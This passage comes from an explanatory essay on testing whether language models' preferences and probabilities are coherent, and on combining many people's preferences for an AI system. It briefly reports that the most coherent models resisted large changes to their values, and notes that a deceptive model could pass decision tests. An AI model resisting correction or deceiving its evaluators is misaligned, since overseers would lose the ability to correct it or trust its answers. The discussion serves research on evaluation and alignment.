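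A model that chose the alligator all 140 times would pass this test, because the win rates would never fall. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed from rung to rung. A model can also fail without having circular preferences. Under the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, a better outcome can win less often if the model's judgements of it vary more. A drop from 95% to 90% is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. A drop from 60% to 40% is much stronger evidence, because the model then usually prefers the worse rung to the alligator and the alligator to the better rung.

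Reasoning also helped in a more traditional test, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models satisfied the axioms more consistently, across several model families and sizes. They then tried to induce emotions, either with a prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. This reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly but could change the models' choices drastically. For example, Qwen3-4B normally gambled when the gamble had the higher expected payoff, but it almost never gambled after a prompt about fear.

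A model can be fairly coherent within each conversation but have different preferences in different conversations. If a value learner pools the answers from all of them, it may find contradictions that no single conversation contains. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role.

### The same question in other words

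A prompt about fear arguably gives the model a different role, but changing an option's label or position should not affect the model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes choices between two identical portfolios, where the options differ only in label and position. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on this check and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, because both had a strong bias towards one label. All the models did well on a check of whether they preferred more to less. They did worst on the requirement that adding a third option should not change the comparison between the first two.

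Researchers often present each pair in both orders and average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did. If a model picks whichever option is labeled A in both orders, they interpret it as indifferent. That is reasonable when the two options are equally good, but a strong enough bias toward the label A can also hide a real preference.

The order of presentation affected moral choices too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of choices each. The sets differed in the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of moral principles could explain the model's choices. The model followed its ranking decisively in only 8 of those sets, choosing the same way at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fit a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

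Andrews would penalise a model for answering paraphrases differently, because the formal problem is the same. This is the right default for a value learner, but someone has to check that the paraphrases express the same proposition, since the reworded question about saving lives expressed a different one.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities as weights, and these can be incoherent even before any values are assigned. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a system that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For most items, the labels are that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

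Jev's probabilities for the three labels, each asked about separately, summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The language model Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error. Its probabilities, calculated from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes", summed to 0.71 on average. It rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

A system that multiplied the values of three equally likely cases by Jev's probabilities and added the results would get a total about 14% too large. Jeffrey's formula divides by the total probability, which corrects an excess spread evenly over the cases but not one that falls mostly on a single case.

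Chance can't explain Jev's errors, because repeating a question changed its answer by only 0.012 on average. Wording may explain some of them. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. That is about as large as its error on negations, where the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1 but were off by 0.064. Li and colleagues had no other paraphrases to compare, so they couldn't tell how much of the failure was due to logic rather than wording.

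### Coherence on the stock market

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied de Finetti's test to forecasts of share prices. They gave 15 models a share's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. The four basic ranges can be combined into 14 propositions that are neither impossible nor certain.

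In one bad case, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either range. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who put a third of the stake on each range and a third against the return falling in either would make a sure profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

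GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Such remarks could raise incoherence about tenfold. The largest effects came from a user's optimism about the share, or a guess of 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. But the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt.

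A value learner could use the same method and ask about a swim, a swim with cramp and a swim without cramp in one conversation. The answers would probably be more consistent. But the model might make them consistent only within that conversation, and act on different estimates when given one of the cases alone.

### Nobody seems to have tested averaging directly

These studies test rankings, gambles or probabilities. No published study appears to ask language models to value A, B and "A or B" and then check whether the third value lies between the other two, or whether one P and one Q fit a whole list of propositions. Mazeika and colleagues' test with uncertain events comes closest. It checks, for example, whether the value of an election is close to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. But the average gap across events can be small even if some events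 rank above their best result or below their worst, or if no single set of probabilities explains overlapping events.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests a rule that has the same form as averaging, but with probabilities in place of values. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible result of a further examination, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' probabilities departed from this rule considerably more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the paper's tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

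Testing averaging directly would take little work. A researcher could choose ten exclusive outcomes, ask a model to value them and a few dozen of their disjunctions, and find the smallest change to the answers that would make them all coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests the same rule for probabilities, leaves out questions whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or hardly depend on the unknown fact, because such questions can make a model look coherent when it isn't. A test of values could take a similar precaution by using outcomes that clearly differ in value, since nearly equal values would make averaging too easy to satisfy.

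Questions that use "or" also need careful wording. "You receive a parrot or a mug" sounds like an offer to choose, and a free choice may be worth as much as the better of the two. The question should specify that exactly one of the two will happen and that the model doesn't know which. The researcher should also ask for the probabilities. If the model's valuations imply that the parrot is likely but its stated probability is low, either its beliefs are inconsistent or it doesn't value the disjunction as a probability-weighted average of the two outcomes.

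### Do the answers guide behaviour?

Answers can pass every test described so far and still predict poorly what a model will do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether models' decisions reveal more than their stated probabilities. They did in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model settings.

The discrepancy was larger for Llama 4 Scout than for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% for Llama, and by about 5% to 6% on average for the other two. A model should also shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. Only Llama clearly violated this condition, in the task about fever. Stated probabilities therefore seem to be an imperfect but useful guide to the stronger models' decisions.

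The evidence on stated preferences is less encouraging. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which seven language models entered writing competitions with persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The researchers worked out each model's preferences from pairwise choices, then told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking, and a panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

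No model wrote reliably better for the outcomes it preferred, on any of the tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference compared with a competition that promised nothing. The models could have written better, because an instruction to make the greatest possible effort clearly improved their writing. They were also sensitive to what the sponsor offered, since they wrote worse overall when the prize was something like research into biological weapons.

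One commenter suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers answered that harmful prizes in the same prompts had changed the models' behaviour, and that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their reasoning. But the experiment had no human comparison. A professional translator might work equally hard for every client, whatever the client planned to do with the money, and still care deeply about pandas.

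Mazeika and colleagues report a closer link between preferences and answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the painting to which they had assigned the highest utility. But this question is hypothetical too. For now, choices between pairs of outcomes are better evidence of how a model evaluates descriptions than of what it will work to bring about.

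### Coherent values can be bad

If a model passed all these tests, its answers would fit some set of probabilities and values, but these could be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecast is coherent, and a model that coherently prefers more suffering to less would also pass.

A pass wouldn't prove that the answers were honest either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that a model that passes its decision tests behaves, in the cases tested, just like some nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

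Training a model to be coherent doesn't determine which values it ends up with. Anna could repair her six answers by changing the 7 for "A or C" to 8.9. She could also keep the 7 and either lower "A or B" from 6 to 2.5 or raise "B or C" from 1 to 2.4. Each change makes her answers coherent, but they imply different beliefs about where her sister will go. Any of them would eliminate a penalty for incoherence, and training might make whichever change is smallest.

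Mazeika and colleagues found that the most coherent models were also less willing to accept large changes to their values. The researchers found some of those values alarming, so they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played people drawn from US census data. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers had to decide whose preferences should count and how to combine them, since neither question can be settled by testing for coherence.

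## Combining the preferences of several people

A system that serves many people needs one set of preferences to act on, but people disagree even when each person's preferences are coherent. The best-known theorem on combining preferences assumes that if everyone prefers A to B, the group should too, which is hard to reject.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people whose preferences among lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The group also has preferences, which obey the same axioms and respect unanimity. This second requirement, the Pareto condition, has two parts. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the group prefers A. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

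u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, and later authors supplied correct proofs. Since the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility for an option depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the options, and so is the group's. The function from individual utilities to group utility therefore takes midpoints to midpoints, and any continuous function that does this is a weighted sum plus a constant. The result also holds approximately when the group slightly violates the Pareto condition. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the violation is at most ε, the group's utility differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2.

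The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so someone has to decide how to compare one person's unit with another's. A common choice is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. If the options are a medicine that one person needs to survive and a flavour of ice cream that another slightly prefers, this method gives both preferences equal weight.

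Critics also object that the theorem gives no weight to equality. Suppose that under one plan, a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a treatment worth 10. Under another, it decides whether both get the treatment or neither does. Each patient has an expected utility of 5 under both plans, so the group must be indifferent between them, although the first is certain to leave one patient much worse off than the other. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, counts this insensitivity to inequality among the most important criticisms of Harsanyi's approach.

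### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds. When people have to judge the odds for themselves, they can agree on a choice because their disagreements about how likely the outcomes are offset their disagreements about how good those outcomes would be. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some residents expect the bridge to bring in a flood of foreign goods and customs, and welcome the end of a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life but expect only a little extra trade, so both groups favour the bridge. Suppose the two groups are equally large and not building the bridge is worth 0 to everyone.

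| | Probability of a flood | Value of a flood | Value of a little trade | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Traditionalists | 0.1 | −20 | 3 | 0.7 |

Every resident wants the bridge. But if we average the two probabilities, which gives 0.45, the bridge is worth 5.05 to the modernisers and −7.35 to the traditionalists, a total of −2.3. A planner who combined beliefs and values separately would therefore refuse to build it.

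Mongin calls such agreement spurious and thinks it gives an outside observer no reason to build, because the observer is supposed to rely on the residents' own reasons, which conflict. He had already proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general in Savage's theory. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, a group that obeys Savage's axioms and prefers A to B whenever everyone does must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single person. With the full Pareto condition, no such group preferences exist.

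### Broome's theorem for valued propositions

Broome asked whether Harsanyi's theorem holds when the things people rank are propositions. As before, he sets V(T) to 0, so the certain proposition T is neutral news for each person and for the group. His first result needs only weak assumptions. Each person and the group satisfy Bolker's axioms, the group satisfies the Pareto condition, and for each person there is some proposition that is not neutral to them but is neutral to everyone else. The group's weighted desirability is then a weighted sum of individual ones, with positive weights:

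Q(A) = e₁Q₁(A) + … + eₙQₙ(A)

The reason is much the same as in Harsanyi's theorem. If Q₁(A), …, Qₙ(A) are all 0, everyone considers A neutral, so the group must too. Weighted desirabilities add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and Bolker's propositions can always be divided further. Together, these properties provide the midpoints that Harsanyi got from coin tosses.

To get desirabilities, we divide by probabilities. If everyone and the group share one probability function P, dividing both sides by P(A) gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. Otherwise the theorem can fail, even when the individuals agree with one another. In Broome's first counterexample, paraphrased here with names added, Ruth and Sam consider the four cases equally likely.

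| | Ruth's value | Sam's value | Their probability | Group's probability | Group's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Only Ruth wins | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Only Sam wins | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Both lose | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |

The group thinks Ruth is three times as likely as Sam to be the only winner, though neither of them thinks so. Yet it never overrides a unanimous preference. If a proposition is worth r to Ruth and s to Sam, it is worth

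2(r + s) / (4 + r − s)

to the group, and this number goes up whenever r or s does. "Ruth wins" is worth 1 to her and 0 to Sam, which makes it worth 0.4 to the group. "Sam wins" is worth 0.67. Broome proves that no permissible change of scale turns the group's values into a sum of Ruth's and Sam's.

This group could become utilitarian by adopting the probabilities that Ruth and Sam share. That isn't possible in Broome's second counterexample, where two people have different probabilities. Their desirabilities are unbounded, so their beliefs can't be described any other way. A coherent group ranking that respects unanimity still exists, because the two people's preferences are closely connected. Each finds some propositions arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, but anything neutral to one is worth between −2 and ⅔ to the other.

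### What restores the theorem

Broome recovers Harsanyi's result with two assumptions that rule out both counterexamples. The first is that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded above and below. The second is that people's preferences are strongly independent, meaning that for any person and any proposition A, there is another proposition that the person ranks equally with A and that everyone else considers neutral.

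These assumptions also force everyone to have the same probabilities. Each proposition can be represented by one long list of everyone's probabilities and weighted desirabilities. The list for T has a 1 for every probability and a 0 for every weighted desirability. Now suppose a series of propositions gets better and better for Ruth but stays neutral for everyone else. As Ruth's desirability grows, a given amount of weighted desirability for her requires less and less probability, and Broome shows that this holds for the others' probabilities too. In the limit, the list has a 1 for Ruth's weighted desirability and a 0 for every probability. Each other person has a similar list. Every proposition's list is a combination of these lists and the one for T. Only T's list contributes any probability, and it contributes the same amount for everyone.

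So if people meet Broome's two conditions but disagree about even one probability, no coherent group ranking can respect all their unanimous preferences. Bradley's *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism* (2003) also finds that, within Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, identical probabilities are necessary and sufficient for the group's expected utility to be a weighted sum. Bradley derives the shared probabilities from a Pareto condition and a requirement that the rankings be separable in a particular sense.

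The independence assumption is implausible for real people. Broome points out that nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, but the assumption requires something that is just as bad for one person while everyone else is indifferent to it. If Ruth loves her family, anything that bad for her is presumably bad for them too. Broome doubts that a much weaker assumption would be enough. With objective probabilities, however, the only requirement is that for each person there are two options that they rank differently and everyone else ranks equally, which is easy to believe.

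The assumption of unbounded desirabilities is harder to judge because it is unclear what such preferences are like, but Broome thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone had them. A third assumption, easy to overlook, is that everyone agrees on what is impossible, though a committed atheist and a believer may not. The assumption is needed because Bolker's theory leaves out propositions with probability zero, so people who disagree about which propositions those are would not share the same list.

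The looser fit between rankings and numbers in Bolker's theory makes it harder to find a group utility that is a sum, though Broome had expected it to make this easier. He suspects that other versions of the theorem work only because they require the group to respect unanimity about gambles that could never take place. He is more confident in a version about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. Judgements about how good an uncertain prospect is for someone already presuppose one set of probabilities for everybody, so this version needs only the weak assumptions.

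Relaxing the standard of rationality doesn't give the group much more freedom. Bradley (2022) drops most of expected utility theory and considers an impartial judge who can measure and compare people's well-being. The judge prefers a policy that turns out at least as well in every circumstance, and can take equality into account when responding to individual prospects. Bradley shows that even this judge must evaluate everyone's prospects in the same way and be neutral about uncertainty. For example, the judge could not treat a risky policy as worse for Sam than for Ruth because Sam hates risk.

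### Respecting unanimity only about outcomes

Many economists avoid these results by limiting the Pareto condition to final outcomes, an approach they call ex post. The group must agree with its members if they all prefer one outcome to another, but it can ignore their unanimous preferences about uncertain prospects such as the bridge. The argument for this is that democracy requires a government to respect people's wants, but not their mistaken forecasts.

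Broome once defended this approach, but he now objects that it needs outcomes whose value to people doesn't depend on their beliefs. Such outcomes are hard to find, as the example of the swim that might end in cramp showed. In Bolker's theory there are none, because every proposition divides into further possibilities that may be better or worse. If the group must respect unanimity about any propositions in the theory, it will be respecting people's beliefs as well as their wants.

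He adds that the objection may not be conclusive, because complete worlds might serve as outcomes. But this brings back the utility function over worlds. Nobody can compare complete worlds, and Bolker's axioms do not determine the utility of any single world, so a system could not observe whether two people agreed about complete worlds.

A system can get some of the benefit with less detail. If it asks the residents about "the bridge brings a flood of foreign goods" as well as "we build the bridge", their answers of 10 and −20 to the first show that their agreement on the second is spurious. Preferences over the finer propositions still depend on beliefs, such as whether foreign goods create jobs, but on fewer of them.

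Mongin considers another restriction, under which a group must respect a unanimous preference only if its members also agree on the probabilities and values behind it. This avoids his impossibility theorem, but he gives an example in which even a unanimous belief should carry no weight. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then report a probability of 0.1 that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 0.9, so both must have drawn white, and an observer can be certain that the number was even. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's reports and reconsider, but people who rate an AI system's answers usually work separately.

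Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, separate objective uncertainty, such as the toss of a fair coin, from uncertainty that people must judge for themselves. In one of their proposals, the group follows a unanimous preference between prospects only when the uncertainty is objective, and people need to agree on probabilities only for that kind of uncertainty. An AI system could use this rule wherever good statistics exist, but someone must decide which statistics count as objective.

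The group can also leave some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a theorem in which the group adds up people's values but uses a set of probability functions, each a mixture of functions its members find plausible. If the set for the bridge runs from the traditionalists' 0.1 to the modernisers' 0.8, the total value of building ranges from 2.6 to −7.2. The group then has no preference either way, which seems to describe its situation accurately.

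### Averaging the arrows

Demski tentatively proposed a simpler method, based on picturing propositions as arrows with components P and Q. It combines people's preferences by averaging their arrows, though he had not worked this out in detail. The average of several coherent agents is also coherent, because the averaged P and Q still add up over mutually exclusive propositions. The averaged Q also has the form that Broome's first result requires.

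But averaging can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose two people are comparing options A and B.

| | P(A) | V(A) | Q(A) | P(B) | V(B) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Person 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.205 |

Both people prefer A, but B has the higher average value, 0.68 to A's 0.32. Person 2 gives both options low values and thinks A is much more likely than person 1 does, so the average for A comes mostly from person 2's low value. The average for B comes mostly from person 1, who gives both options high values.

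Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Suppose treatment A cures 9 of 10 mild cases and 10 of 50 severe ones, while treatment B cures 40 of 50 mild cases and 1 of 10 severe ones. A has the higher cure rate for both kinds of patient, but overall it cures only 19 of 60 patients while B cures 41 of 60. This happens because doctors gave A mostly to severe cases and B mostly to mild ones.

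The reversal can't happen if everyone gives each of the compared options the same probability. If both people give A the probability p, the averaged desirability is

[pV₁(A) + pV₂(A)] / 2p = [V₁(A) + V₂(A)] / 2

and p drops out. In the example, A would then be worth 0.55 and B 0.45. The probability of A needn't equal that of B. It is even enough for the ratio between the two people's probabilities to be the same for both options, because each person then has the same influence on both averages.

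The result of averaging also depends on which numbers represent a person's ranking, for example Clara's or David's. Suppose a third traveller, Hugo, thinks the four possible destinations equally likely, and values the village at 0.44, the badlands at −0.44, and the city and the swamp at 0. Averaging his arrows with Clara's gives the city 0.5 and the village 0.47, while averaging them with David's gives the city 0.4 and the village 0.42. A system given only the rankings could not determine which destination the pair preferred.

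### An agreement that settles bets

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a closely related problem, in which several people build one machine to act for all of them. A plan for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, where each person judges by their own beliefs. In one example from the paper, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

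Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20, whatever the colour. With equal weights, the robot halves the cake and both get 20. But both would rather have a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights produce this plan, and that every plan based on fixed weights is worse for Alice, Bob or both.

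Their general theorem is that a Pareto optimal machine evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies the person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5, observing a red cake changes these to 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, halving it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If people have the same beliefs, the weights never change relative to each other, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

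The shift can be fast. If one person gave a probability of 0.8 to each of ten independent events that occurred, and another gave each 0.6, the first person's weight relative to the second's becomes almost 18 times what it was.

The proof of the theorem also shows what goes wrong when we average arrows. It uses an imaginary coin toss that decides whether Alice's beliefs and values are the right ones or Bob's are. An agent with averaged arrows reasons as if there had been such a toss. In the example with options A and B, person 2 thought A five times as likely as person 1 did, so the agent treats news of A as evidence that the coin favoured person 2, who values everything less. This inference makes sense for an observation, such as the colour of the cake, but not for an option that the machine is about to choose, because the choice is no evidence about whose beliefs are right. Critch and Russell's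 weights therefore use the probabilities of the observations given the machine's acts, and ignore how likely anyone thought the acts were. With that restriction, Demski's proposal gives the right answer.

By Mongin's standard, though, the deal over the cake is spurious, since Alice and Bob agree to it only because each thinks the other is wrong. The plan always produces a total utility of 30, while halving the cake always produces 40. I expect a parent dividing the cake would halve it, whatever the children had bet. Critch and Russell have in mind two companies or countries that will build a shared machine only if both expect to benefit. The parties' own expectations matter here because either can refuse the deal. The loser may still want to back out after seeing the cake, but the result assumes that the machine carries out the plan anyway.

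Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists further limits. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a machine that served only Alice would satisfy it. The theorem assumes that everyone knows what the others believe and has already taken those beliefs into account. If Bob had seen the baker at work, for example, Alice should change her forecast instead of betting against him. People may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

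### Training on many people's judgments

A chatbot's reward model usually learns from the pooled comparisons of many people. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and Procaccia (2026) treat this as a problem of finding fair principles for combining people's different values. The training method already combines them by a particular rule, whether or not its designers chose it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the standard method ranks answers as a Borda count does, by how often each beats the others.

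Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If each answer is compared equally often with the other two, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, it would rank A first. Counting wins also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. If 60% slightly prefer A and 40% would find it disastrous, A still wins a direct comparison.

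A Borda count at least respects unanimity, but an actual reward model may not. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even with optimal training, such a model can give answer B a higher reward than answer A when everyone prefers A.

Constraining the model to respect unanimity would fix that error, but it would also make the model respect spurious agreement. If the residents were asked only whether to build the bridge, they would all say yes, and the data would not show that they expect opposite results. A system can learn this only by asking for their probabilities and the values they assign to more specific propositions.

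The system could then replace everyone's probabilities with one forecast and add up the values, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. If it forecasts a flood with probability q, the bridge is worth 1 + 9q to the modernisers and 3 − 23q to the traditionalists, a total of 4 − 14q. Above a forecast of about 0.29, the system would refuse to build a bridge that everyone wants. It would usually be better to tell the residents the forecast first and ask them again. If the forecast were 0.2, residents who believed it would no longer agree with each other, because the bridge would be worth 2.8 to the modernisers and −1.6 to the traditionalists. The total would still be positive, so the system would still build the bridge, but now against the wishes of half the country.
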